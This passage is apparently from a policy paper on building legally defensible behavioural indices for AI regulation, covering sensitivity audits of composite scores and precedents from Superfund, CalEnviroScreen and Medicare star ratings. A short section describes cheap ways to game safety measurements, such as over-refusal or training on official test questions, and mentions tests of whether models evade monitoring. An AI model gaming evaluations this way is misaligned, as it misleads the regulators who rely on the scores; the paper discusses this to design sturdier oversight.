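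A similar shift has already weakened one measure used in law, the amount of computation used to train a model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, so a company can end up below a threshold without trying to avoid it.

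### What carries over to a behavioural index

A loss limit is a voluntary cap on a system's ability, so a developer near it benefits from a worse result, whereas a legal behavioural index would reward a better one. Developers can sometimes improve a behavioural score by making the system safer, but making loss look worse has no such benefit. Failing a legal test could also cost a company its market, while breaking a voluntary promise loses it some trust.

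Kaplan's argument about customers applies to both. A measurement is easier to manipulate when nobody who pays for the product would notice:

| Measurement | A cheap way to move it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Change the training goal near the end | Hardly anyone outside the company |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Refuse anything that looks similar | Customers with legitimate requests |
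| Protecting privacy | Block only text that looks like a phone number | People whose other details leak, if they ever find out |
| Honesty | Add a warning to every answer | Most users, who may learn to ignore it |

The privacy case resembles loss most closely, because the people harmed are often not customers. A regulator should put more of its own testing into privacy than into behaviours that customers already watch.

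Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't reflect the effects of that stage. An honesty or privacy test would have the same problem if the regulator ran it on a model before the developer had finished training it or connected it to email, files and other tools. The regulator should test the system that customers will get.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would make it harder for developers to benefit from changing a single number. But the index could encourage them to lower their scores by neglecting benchmarks that customers do not care about, such as puzzles, while continuing to improve at commercial work.

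Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who can test unreleased models and have access similar to an employee's. For a behavioural index, these evaluators could examine the training data to find out whether a developer had taught its model the official questions, which a test of the finished system might not reveal.

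## Checking whether the verdict survives other reasonable choices

A system can pass or fail because of choices that the regulator could reasonably have made differently. A sensitivity audit measures how often this happens. The regulator recalculates the index under other defensible rules and counts the verdicts that change. It should do this before adopting a rule and again as new systems reach the market, because verdicts that are stable for one group of systems may not be for the next.

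### How to run the audit

1. List the options for each choice, with a written reason for each, before calculating any scores.
2. Calculate every system's verdict under the proposed rule.
3. Recalculate the verdicts under every combination of the listed options.
4. Report the share of combinations in which each system passes, and the share of systems whose verdict ever changes.
5. Switch one choice at a time, under every setting of the others, to find which choice changes the most verdicts.

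The list of options needs limits, or the audit will include rules that nobody would adopt:

| Choice | Options worth testing | An option to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | A straight-line scale, or logarithms | A scale on which a worse result scores higher |
| Weights | Equal weights, or an expert panel's weights | Almost all the weight on one behaviour |
| Formula | Weighted average, or geometric mean | The highest score alone |
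| Missing results | Average the remaining tests, or count the missing one as zero | Award the missing test full marks |
| Cutoff | Values based on low, middle and high estimates of harm | A value chosen to pass a particular company |

Three cutoffs and two options for each of the other choices give 48 combinations. If experts could defend any privacy weight between 0.15 and 0.25, no list could include every possibility, but the regulator can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws weights at random from that range thousands of times and recalculates the verdicts each time.

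### Two providers near an invented cutoff

The Systemic Risk Index, EuroSafeAI's equally weighted average of four risks, provides real scores for an example. EuroSafeAI sets no pass mark, so the cutoff of 58.5 used here is invented for illustration. Two of the nine providers, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, score just above it:

| Provider | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation | Average |
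|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 |

These are worst-case scores, not adjusted for capability. Each total is the plain average of its row and is within about a point of the mean worst-case score that Emmerson and colleagues give for that provider's models. The order reverses in the dashboard's average view, where Z.ai's models average about 81.3 and xAI's about 79.4.

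Suppose the regulator could also defend weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, a geometric mean, and a floor of 45 on every risk:

| Rule | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, equal weights | 59.6, pass | 59.3, pass |
| Weighted average, new weights | 57.8, fail | 58.7, pass |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 58.4, fail | 58.9, pass |
| Geometric mean, new weights | 56.6, fail | 58.3, fail |
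| Weighted average, equal weights, floor of 45 | 59.6, fail | 59.3, pass |

Counting versions with and without the floor, there are eight combinations. xAI passes in one of them and Z.ai in six, although xAI has the higher score under the original rule. Anthropic and OpenAI always pass and the other five providers always fail, so the verdict changes for two of the nine providers, or 22%.

The audit should also test combinations of changes, because Z.ai passes after any single change and fails only when the weights and the formula both change.

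Changing the scale also requires converting the cutoff, because the old number no longer means the same thing. If the regulator stretched each risk's scores so that the worst provider got 0 and the best got 100, xAI would score about 71 and Z.ai about 74. A system with 58.5 on every risk would score 75.8 on the new scale, and both providers would fail if that were the cutoff. If the regulator instead set the cutoff so that four providers still passed, both would pass. The audit report therefore has to state how the cutoff was converted.

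### How much each choice matters

Variance-based sensitivity measures estimate how much of the spread in the results comes from each choice. xAI's index is 59.6, 57.8, 58.4 or 56.6 across the four combinations of weights and formula. It averages 59.0 with equal weights and 57.2 with the new ones, a gap of about 1.8 points. The gap between the averages for the two formulas is about 1.2 points. When each choice has two equally likely options, its share of the variance is proportional to the square of its gap, so the weights account for about 68% and the formula for 32%.

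The general measure is

first-order share = variance of the average results for each option/total variance

This is Paruolo and colleagues' main effect, applied to a choice instead of a sub-score. It measures the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the regulator settled that choice.

The regulator can also apply it to verdicts by counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Without the floor, Z.ai passes in three of the four combinations. The weights and the formula each have a first-order share of one third. The remaining third is their interaction, an effect that neither choice has alone. A second measure, the total effect, is a choice's first-order share plus every interaction that involves it, which comes to two thirds for both choices. If a choice has a small first-order share but a large total effect, the regulator could wrongly dismiss it after testing it alone.

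These shares depend on the options tested. If the alternative weights had been 0.24, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26, the choice of weights would have accounted for only about 8% of the variance in xAI's index. The report should therefore give the range of options beside every share.

### When one test decides the result

The choice of tests can matter as much as the formula. One of the eleven benchmarks behind the manipulation score presents human-rights scenarios to a model twice, first with instructions to defend individual liberty and then with instructions to defend state authority. A wide gap between the two answers counts as a failure. xAI scored 0.2 on this benchmark and Z.ai scored 31.4. A critic could object that a model with a wide gap was only playing its assigned role.

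Without that benchmark, xAI's manipulation score rises from 41.4 to 45.5, which clears the floor of 45. xAI then passes with either the new weights (59.0) or the geometric mean (59.8), but not with both (58.2). The legality of xAI's models under this imaginary rule would depend largely on whether one disputed test was included.

The same figures show that the way missing data is handled can decide a verdict. If xAI had no result on that benchmark, its manipulation score would be 45.5 averaged over the other ten, but 41.4 with the missing result counted as zero.

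A more extreme case comes from a separate index described on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* page. Z.ai's GLM-5 scores 73, 96, 0 and 82 on four equally weighted dimensions, for a total of 63 and a grade of C. Leaving out the dimension with the zero would raise the total to 84 and the grade to A, while using a geometric mean would lower them to zero and D.

### California's pollution index

California uses an index called CalEnviroScreen to decide which neighbourhoods qualify for reserved climate funds. It ranks census tracts, the small areas used for population statistics, by pollution and how vulnerable their residents are. Tracts in the top quarter count as disadvantaged communities, which must receive at least 25% of the money that polluters pay into a state fund. They have received at least $7.2 billion since 2015, according to CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation.

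Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool*, rebuilt the index from public data and audited it. Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), gives the detailed figures. The version of the index they studied converted 21 indicators to percentile ranks, averaged the ranks into one score for pollution and one for population, and multiplied the two scores.

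Multiplying the two scores favours tracts that score fairly high on both. A tract with scores of 9.2 and 4.3 gets 39.6 and narrowly misses the cutoff, while one with 6.5 and 6.1 gets 39.7 and qualifies. Averaging would put the first tract ahead, by 6.75 to 6.3.

Huynh and colleagues varied three choices: whether to scale by percentile rank or standard score, whether to multiply or average the scores, and whether to add health indicators, such as cancer and kidney disease, to the original ones. Across the eight combinations, 16.1% of all tracts changed designation at least once. Changing only the scaling method altered the designation of 5.3%. The ranking was less reliable at the cutoff, where it affected funding, than at the 95th percentile. A tract at the cutoff could move across 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th.

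Designation increased a tract's funding by an estimated 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%), based on a comparison of tracts just above and just below the cutoff. That came to about $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or roughly $1 million each.

Different versions of the index also favour different people. Adding health indicators would reduce the influence of low birthweight, which disproportionately affects Black infants, so some tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation. Measuring lung disease with surveys, instead of emergency visits for asthma, would help tracts with many immigrants. Huynh and colleagues searched for the settings that most favoured or harmed one political party, and found they could raise the number of designated tracts in its districts by 39% or cut it by 34%. An official could choose settings for partisan reasons without admitting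 it, because each setting looks technical.

They mainly recommend using more than one model. California had already begun to honour designations from both the current and the previous version of the index, which reduced the sensitivity they measured by 40.7%. Adding their own alternative as a third model would reduce it by 71%. They also suggest blending several models into one score, funding tracts in tiers, holding lotteries weighted by score and uncertainty, and appointing an outside committee that includes community leaders.

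The problem returned with the fifth version of the index in July 2026. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin dropped out of the top quarter between the draft and the final version. State officials told CalMatters that newer data and corrections had changed scores slightly across the state, and that the index ranks tracts rather than measuring absolute burden. CalEPA, the state's environmental agency, proposed to keep the designation of every tract that qualified in 2022 (*California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities*, 2026). LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* reports that about 80% of designated communities had stayed the same in the draft, and that state scientists defend their methods as easy to apply widely without losing accuracy. Simplicity is valuable here because residents can follow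 one published calculation more easily than a blend of several.

Honouring several versions of an index suits a funding programme, where wrongly excluding a poor and polluted neighbourhood is usually worse than including one too many. In AI law, the equivalent rule would pass any system that passed under at least one version. xAI would pass under that rule because of the single favourable combination. A legislature worried about dangerous systems might instead require a system to pass under every version, and both xAI and Z.ai would then fail. A lottery may be a fair way to share limited money, but a developer could reasonably object to losing its market by chance. A regulator could still use a lottery to choose which borderline systems to inspect.

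### English hospital ranks

The English star ratings had a similar weakness. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, built a composite index for 117 acute hospitals and recalculated it in Monte Carlo simulations. They separated variation that hospitals could control from variation they could not, such as chance differences between years, and found that chance alone made the scores considerably uncertain. The ranks also changed with the weights or the rules for combining indicators. Subtle changes to these moved some hospitals more than 50 places, almost half the length of the league table.

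In a follow-up, *Public services* (2006), Jacobs, Goddard and Smith applied similar tests to the government's star ratings and its ratings of local authorities. They also examined whether year-to-year changes in rank reflected real improvement or random variation. They again found that technical judgements could significantly affect the score. Jacobs advised readers to view league tables "with caution", according to the University of York's *Rankings of public services* (2007).

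A legal audit should count changed verdicts, because a large change in rank does not always change the verdict. If the lowest ten of the 117 hospitals failed, a hospital that moved from 30th to 80th would still pass, while one that moved from 107th to 108th would fail. Changes in rank can still show the regulator that a different cutoff would be unstable.

### Whether every rule looks fragile

The most common statistic, the share of systems whose verdict changes at least once (16.1% in California), can only stay the same or rise as the auditor adds versions of the index. A defender of the index could therefore object, with some justification, that an auditor who tries enough versions can make any rule look arbitrary. For this reason, the auditor should fix the list of versions in advance and also report how often each system passes.

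But many verdicts do not change however many weights the auditor tries. A weighted average always lies between a system's lowest and highest sub-scores, as does a geometric mean. Anthropic's lowest score in the EuroSafeAI example is 59.8, so no set of weights could bring it below 58.5. Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral have no score above 54, so no set of weights could make them pass. The remaining four can change, but some only under extreme weights:

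| Provider | Verdict with equal weights | Change in weight that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Pass | Manipulation above 29% |
| Z.ai | Pass | Manipulation above 30% |
| OpenAI | Pass | Manipulation above 81% |
| Google | Fail | Weapons at 82% or more |

All four risks start with a weight of 25%. Each calculation changes the weight on one risk and divides the rest equally among the other three. Hardly anyone would defend a weight of 81% on manipulation, but 30% is easy to defend. The table therefore shows which two verdicts are fragile and which two are secure, without a list of alternative weights.

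Published audits of other indices have also found stable results. *The ESG-FLW Index*, which compares uses for surplus food, varied its weights by up to 20%. Giving the food to people scored between 82.8 and 87.2, and composting it scored between 27.7 and 33.8. *TBOE maturity assessment model for standard digitalization* gives its subject a score of 0.502, in a stage that runs from 0.3 to 0.8, and none of 1,000 simulations moved it to another stage. Neither case was close to a boundary, so these results do not show that verdicts would be stable in borderline cases.

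The weights under which xAI fails are no more extreme than those in these audits, since 0.2 and 0.3 are each 20% away from 0.25. An agency could make its rule look robust by testing only tiny changes, so developers and the public should be able to propose alternatives to test before anyone sees the results. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) calls for similar safeguards in tools like California's: statistical checks at every step and outside validation through the communities concerned.

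A fragile verdict can still be right. If a legislature gives manipulation a weight of 0.3 because it considers manipulation especially harmful, xAI fails for a reason the legislature intended. xAI would pass with equal weights, but that doesn't make the legislature's choice a mistake. Fragility is a stronger objection when the verdict depends on something nobody meant to decide, such as how the formula handles a missing result.

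### What to do with borderline systems

Further testing helps when better measurements could settle the verdict. xAI would pass in all eight combinations if a longer and more realistic test raised its manipulation score from 41.4 to at least 46.3 and its other scores stayed the same. Z.ai would need 48.8, less than a point above its present score. The extra tests should therefore concentrate on manipulation. If xAI's score stayed the same, more test questions would not settle whether manipulation should have a weight of 0.25 or 0.3, and the regulator would have to apply the weights set by law.

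This approach also limits the cost, since only two of the nine providers would need extra tests. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, recommends a similar tiered strategy for general-purpose models, in which only some models undergo the more rigorous and expensive safety evaluations.

A provisional verdict makes sense when the remaining uncertainty is about how the system behaves in ordinary use. The regulator could allow it to serve a limited number of customers for six months, collect reports of harm, and then decide. This is reasonable if the disputed behaviour causes small harms that the developer can correct. If the dispute is about whether the system helps with biological weapons, the provisional verdict should be a refusal, because six months of use could do permanent damage.

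The third option is a wider margin. xAI's index falls by 3 points between its best and worst combinations, so the regulator could pass systems at 61.5 or above, fail those below 55.5, and examine those in between. Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, xAI and Z.ai would be examined further, and the other five would fail. Raising the cutoff to 61.5 would be easier to administer, but it would fail both borderline providers without finding out whether they were dangerous, and it would create the same problem for a system that scored 61.4. The margin for sampling error is separate, and a system near the line may need both margins.

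## Writing the rule so that it can be defended in court and revised

A developer that loses its market because its score falls short by a fraction of a point has a strong reason to sue. The regulator's chances in court depend on whether the legislature gave it the power to set each number and whether it followed the text of its own rule. American judges have reviewed the Superfund site score since the 1980s and, more recently, the star ratings of private Medicare plans.

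### What to fix in the statute and what to delegate

In the Superfund law of 1980, Congress named factors that EPA had to consider, including the population at risk, the hazard of the substances and the threat to drinking water. It left the formula to the agency, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1985), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to the list. An AI statute could divide the work in a similar way:

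| Part of the rule | Who should fix it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours, floors and acceptable harm | Legislature | These are political choices |
| Scales, weights, formula and cutoff | Regulator, after public comment | They need technical evidence and later revision |
| Scorer, sample size and number of attempts | Regulator, in a dated annex | They can change a verdict as much as the cutoff can |
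| Test questions | Independent tester | They must stay secret and change often |
| Choice of tester | Regulator | Developers would choose the most lenient one |
| Right of appeal | Legislature | The regulator should not decide who may challenge it |

Constitutions limit how much power a legislature can delegate. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court struck down two statutes under this test in 1935 but has usually applied it leniently since. The EU's treaties reserve the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation and let the Commission fill in the rest. A statute that named the behaviours and the acceptable level of harm would be much easier to defend under either test than one that told a regulator to build a safety index.

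Giving a regulator vaguely defined powers has also become riskier. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* describes an August 2026 ruling in which the appeals court interpreted the Superfund law for itself. If an AI law only required a regulator to "ensure safety", a court might find that the law did not authorise bans based on an average. If the law expressly let the regulator choose the weights, formula and cutoff, the court would have less to decide.

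### Precise rules and open standards

The main alternative to a precise cutoff is an open standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care or to manage risk appropriately. California's SB 53 is closer to this model because it lets developers design their own practices. Ziosi and colleagues defend it as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. On this view, a legislature should start with an open standard, use it to collect evidence, and then set numerical cutoffs.

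An open standard can cover a danger that nobody listed in advance. But a developer may not learn what the standard requires until a regulator or jury has judged its product, and two officials may judge the same product differently. A precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply. It suits behaviours that testers can measure well and that many systems share, such as leaking personal data.

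A law could let the index decide ordinary cases and allow the regulator to override it for a written reason, such as a serious danger that the tests did not cover. The override should be narrow, because a regulator that can depart from the index whenever it likes is in effect applying an open standard.

### Challenges to the Superfund formula

In *Eagle-Picher*, mining companies argued that EPA had designed its formula for chemical dumps. They said it gave points for any release, regardless of severity, and ignored how dilute mining waste usually is. They also objected that it estimated the nearby population from a radius instead of counting people, and gave no credit for cleanup work already done.

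The court rejected the challenge because it came too late. The law allowed 90 days to contest a regulation, but the companies waited more than a year, until EPA published the list with their sites on it. The judges considered the merits anyway and upheld the formula. An agency may use a simplified model if it explains its assumptions and methods and answers criticism of them. A court will overturn the result only if the simplifications leave the agency without a reasonable basis for it.

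The court accepted EPA's formula as a quick and inexpensive screen because listing led to further study. An AI index that led straight to a ban would be harder to defend, because nobody would correct its errors afterwards.

A formula set by regulation binds everyone, as a later case about a magnesium plant in Utah shows. The plant's smokestack released chlorine gas, so the site got the maximum score for likelihood of release. Nearly all the recorded waste was in separate ponds, yet the formula multiplied the smokestack's release score by the ponds' waste score. Judge Williams (2011), in *US Magnesium, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, compared this to ranking athletics teams by multiplying each team's best single result by its number of members. He still upheld the site's listing, because the regulation required this calculation and the company had challenged only the regulation's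 application.

He added that a company can normally petition an agency to revise a rule and ask a court to review the decision if the agency refuses. AI law will need to allow this too, because a developer founded three years after a rule takes effect could not have challenged it in the first 90 days.

### Challenges to one site's inputs

Owners have done better when they disputed a measurement. By 2018, EPA had faced about two dozen suits over listings in 30 years, according to Reilly (2018), in *Experts scratch heads over rare EPA defeat in listing case*. Judges sided with the challengers five times between 1991 and 1993, and then apparently not again until 2018. These are the main disputes over inputs:

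| Site | Disputed input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Landfill in Delaware | One unfiltered water sample, although EPA's experts advised testing filtered water too | EPA lost, 1992 |
| Landfill in Maryland | Only unfiltered samples, against EPA's own policy | EPA lost, 1992 |
| Quarry in Pennsylvania | Toxicity of boron compounds that EPA had not shown were there | EPA lost, 1992 |
| Tin smelter in Texas | Whether arsenic in the slag could blow away as dust | EPA lost, 1991 and 1993 |
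| Polluted groundwater in Indianapolis | Whether two underground water layers connect | EPA lost, 2018 |
| Wheel-cover factory in Mississippi | Air samples from before the installation of a system to keep vapours out | EPA won, 2020 |
| Polluted groundwater in Minnesota | Whether four underground water layers connect | EPA won, 2022 |

The main lessons Abney (1994) draws from the early defeats in *Unringing the Bell* are that the agency must follow its own policies and must support a contested score with specific evidence. In *Tex Tin Corporation v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, EPA relied on studies of iron and steel slag to argue that tin slag at a Texas site would produce dust. When the company's metallurgist explained why this slag would not, EPA cited the same general studies again. Judge Randolph (1993) pointed out that EPA had never traced any dust to the slag and ordered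 the site off the list.

The two groundwater cases raised nearly the same question but ended differently. In Indianapolis, EPA failed to address three diagrams that appeared to show a layer of clay or similar material between the two bodies of water. In Minnesota, EPA had pump tests, well records and contamination in all four layers. In *Daikin Applied Americas Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Henderson (2022) found that evidence adequate. An AI regulator can likewise expect courts to tolerate some roughness in its measurements, but it should not ignore a developer's evidence that the grader misread an answer.

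In *Meritor, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), Meritor, which had taken on the environmental liabilities of the Mississippi factory's former owner, argued that EPA should have taken account of the company's protective equipment throughout the calculation. It lost because the regulation mentioned such equipment in some steps but not others, and the court treated the omission as deliberate. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that adds a safety filter after the official test, so the rule should state whether later safeguards count.

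A score's distance from the cutoff, here 28.50, also matters. The Texas smelter scored 38.43 with the disputed air score and 17.87 without it, so the outcome depended on that one input. The magnesium plant scored 59.18, and correcting three of its four alleged errors would still have left it with at least 50. The D.C. Circuit's *National Gypsum Co. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1992) vacated the quarry's listing partly because a recalculation might bring its score below the cutoff; the owner did not have to prove that the true score was below it. Before going to court, an AI regulator should therefore recalculate the verdict without each contested input.

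### Medicare plans and the four-star line

Private insurers offer Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to the government's own coverage. CMS rates these plans separately from hospitals, from one to five stars in half-star steps, and plans with at least four stars qualify for bonus payments. A very small difference near the four-star cutoff can therefore decide whether a plan qualifies, and insurers have sued over such differences.

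For 2024, CMS began deleting extreme results before calculating its cut points, the scores at which a plan earns another star on a measure. AIS Health's *SCAN Wins Lawsuit Over 2024 Star Ratings Calculations* (2024) explains that an existing rule barred cut points from moving more than 5% a year in either direction. CMS measured that 5% from simulated 2023 cut points, which it had recalculated as if the deletion rule had already existed.

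Suppose a measure runs from 0 to 100. Last year's real cut point was 80, but it would have been 86 if very low results had been deleted. This year's calculation gives 90. If the cut point can move at most five points from the real 80, it stops at 85, but if the limit is measured from the simulated 86, it can rise to 90. A plan scoring 87 earns the extra star only if the limit is measured from the real cut point.

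Bloomberg Law's *SCAN Health Wins Lawsuit Against HHS Over Bonus Payments* (2024) reports that the insurer SCAN challenged its 3.5-star rating, with $250 million in bonuses at stake. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024) held that the only reasonable interpretation of the regulation required CMS to use the actual cut points. The court set aside the calculation and barred CMS from using the rating. Zing Health's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) records that another judge of the court reached a similar conclusion four days later in a suit by Elevance. CMS then recalculated ratings for plans across the market and promised not to lower any, according to Becker's *CMS recalculates Medicare Advantage star ratings*.

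Elevance sued again over its 2025 ratings. One of its contracts had an overall score of 3.749565, which was 0.000435 below the 3.75 at which CMS rounds up to four stars. Elevance put the lost bonus at $375 million or more. It lost in a Texas federal court in August 2025.

Single phone calls have led to similar disputes. CMS has test callers ring insurers' call centres, partly to check whether the centres can provide an interpreter. UnitedHealthcare sued over one call that lasted less than ten minutes, and a Texas judge ordered CMS to recalculate the insurer's rating and publish it immediately (RISE Health, *Judge orders CMS to recalculate UnitedHealthcare’s 2025 Star ratings*).

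Humana disputed three test calls. The share of its members in plans with at least four stars had fallen from 94% to 25% in a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Humana to appeal loss in MA star ratings lawsuit*, and analysts put the possible loss at $1 billion or more. A judge dismissed its first suit because it had not finished its appeal within CMS. Humana sued again and lost in October 2025, when the judge upheld CMS's policy of not letting call centres ring a test caller back, according to Healthcare Dive. Humana appealed, and in March 2026 HHS, the department that includes CMS, argued in its *Defendants Brief* (2026) that the case was simple enough to decide without oral argument.

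CMS has also won on appeal. In *HMO Louisiana, Inc. v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), decided in June, the D.C. Circuit upheld a rating that included data from a contract the insurer had since merged into another.

The cliff makes such small differences worth suing over. If Elevance's $375 million bonus had risen in a straight line over one full star, a shortfall of 0.000435 would have cost the company about $163,000, probably less than the legal fees. A law that keeps the cliff should at least state how many decimal places count and how to round them.

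### Connecticut v. Teal and the fair total

Compensation also raises the legal question of whether a good total excuses a discriminatory part. The Supreme Court considered a version of this question in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut considered employees for permanent promotion only if they first passed a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, compared with 80% of the 259 white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of the original Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, so Black candidates did better overall.

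Four Black employees who had failed the test sued, and the Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that federal employment law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black employees did not make up for excluding someone with an unjustified test. The state could still defend the test by showing that it measured skills the job required.

Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the employees had used group statistics to prove that the test was discriminatory, the state should be able to answer with the group's overall result. He also warned that employers might abandon tests or hire by quota to avoid lawsuits. In a footnote, he observed that an employer could escape the ruling by making the test one factor in a single overall decision instead of a separate requirement.

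That footnote makes the case less useful to critics of weighted averages. *Teal* concerned a hurdle that people had to clear, and a weighted average removes such hurdles. The case is also about employment law, not product licensing. But Brennan's reasoning supports a floor for equal treatment, because an applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects gains nothing from the system's high score on refusing weapons questions. An employer that used a licensed system as a first screen could still face a claim over that screen.

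### Secret questions and the right to contest a verdict

Developers will want to see the questions they failed, but a regulator that discloses those questions may have to replace them. Two American cases illustrate the options between full secrecy and full disclosure.

Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to score teachers and relied on the scores in dismissing some of them. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a union wanted the questions from an aptitude test that some of its members had failed. The Supreme Court held that the employer did not have to give them directly to the union. The employer had been willing to give them to a psychologist chosen by the union.

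A similar arrangement could work for AI. The regulator would publish the behaviours, the formula, the scorer and its instructions, and some retired questions as examples. A developer that failed would get its sub-scores and the pass marks. An expert chosen by the developer could inspect the disputed questions and answers under a duty of confidence. If the question bank held 20,000 questions and the expert saw 100, the regulator could retire all 100 and lose only 0.5% of the bank.

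Appeals can distort a verdict if they examine only the answers that the scorer marked unsafe. Suppose a system needs 900 safe answers out of 1,000 and gets 895, and the scorer mislabeled 5% of the answers it marked safe and 5% of those it marked unsafe. If reviewers checked only the 105 answers marked unsafe, they would overturn about five, and the system would pass with 900. If they checked all 1,000, they would also find about 45 unsafe answers among the 895 marked safe, and the score would fall to about 855. The appeal body should therefore also regrade a random sample of the answers marked safe.

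### Revising the rule without moving the line

Each version of the rule needs a date, and each verdict should name the version behind it. The regulator also needs a method for converting the cutoff when it replaces a test. One simple method gives a group of systems both tests and matches their averages and spreads:

new cutoff = new mean + (new standard deviation/old standard deviation) × (old cutoff − old mean)

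Suppose the systems average 78 on the old test with a standard deviation of 8, and 72 on the new one with a standard deviation of 10. An old cutoff of 75 becomes 72 + (10/8) × (75 − 78) = 68.25 on the new test.

The simple conversion goes wrong if developers have trained on the old questions. If that training had raised every old score by 4 points without improving behaviour, the old mean without it would be 74 and the new cutoff 73.25. The simple conversion would then have lowered the real standard by 5 points. An AI regulator can keep copies of older systems and run them again, so it should base the conversion on archived systems that trained on neither test. It should also compare each new cutoff with the original as well as the previous one, because small errors can add up over several revisions.

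In SCAN's case, two sensible changes, the limit on movement and the deletion of extreme results, conflicted because CMS's text did not provide for the simulated starting point CMS used. A revision should therefore include a worked calculation that starts from last year's actual numbers.

Developers need perhaps six months' notice of a new version, and a system that has already passed could keep its licence for a fixed period, such as a year. The regulator should be able to act faster when it finds a severe danger, with a prompt hearing afterwards. The law should also state what happens if the regulator misses a deadline for revision. EPA missed the deadline for revising its formula, and the D.C. Circuit upheld new listings anyway in *Linemaster Switch Corp. v. EPA* (1991). Keeping the old version in force avoids a gap in protection, but it gives the regulator little reason to hurry unless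 the regulator must at least explain the delay in public.

The rule should limit retests for the statistical reasons given earlier. It might allow two attempts a year, each with fresh questions. Developers would register each attempt before starting it, so that they could not leave an abandoned bad run out of the count. A change to the model or its tools would require a new test, and earlier failures would stay on the record.

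### A ban or graded consequences

How much procedure a developer can demand depends partly on what it stands to lose. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. A ban on a major product would call for a fuller hearing than a requirement to report incidents every month. Graded consequences let a regulator act on a rough index while it gathers the evidence for something stronger:

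| Result | Consequence | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Passes clearly | Full release, with ordinary incident reports | None needed |
| Close to the cutoff | Extra monitoring and a second test | Written comments |
| Clearly below the cutoff, but clears every floor | Release to a limited number of users, or without access to risky tools | Hearing before the limits take effect |
| Fails a floor for severe harm | No release | Hearing within days, with the ban in force |

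Adding levels also adds thresholds that can be disputed. Grading reduces litigation only if no single threshold is very valuable to cross. Medicare's star ratings have nine levels, but so much money depends on reaching four stars that disputes concentrate on that threshold.

Provisional verdicts and partial release are both unsuitable for harms as severe as help with biological weapons. For those harms, the legislature should write the ban as a floor with its own test and appeal.

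### A checklist for drafters and reviewers

1. State the harm the law is meant to reduce and the consequence of failing. Decide whether the index will ban systems or select them for inspection.
2. List the behaviours, and confirm that a sound test exists for each one. Leave out of the index any behaviour that nobody can yet measure.
3. Fix each scale's end points in original units, and show how much harm occurs at each end.
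4. Choose weights by asking how much of one behaviour should offset a loss in another.
5. Apply the formula to very uneven systems as well as typical ones.
6. Set floors for severe, irreversible or unfairly distributed harms. Check that the floors do not leave the index with nothing to decide.
7. Place the cutoff, and specify the confidence level, scorer, sample size, rounding and treatment of missing results.
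8. Work out the cheapest way for a developer to pass. Test some behaviours outside the index to see whether they get worse.
9. Recalculate the verdicts under other defensible choices, and decide in advance what happens to borderline systems.
10. Assign every number to the legislature, the regulator or the tester, with express authority for each.
11. Include a complete worked calculation in the rule, and have someone outside the agency reproduce it.
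12. Keep the questions, answers and grades for every verdict, and give the developer's expert access to the disputed ones.
13. Set the notice period, retest limit, appeal deadline and method for converting the cutoff to a new test.
14. Set a date for comparing the index with harm in actual use, and give outsiders a way to request a revision before then.
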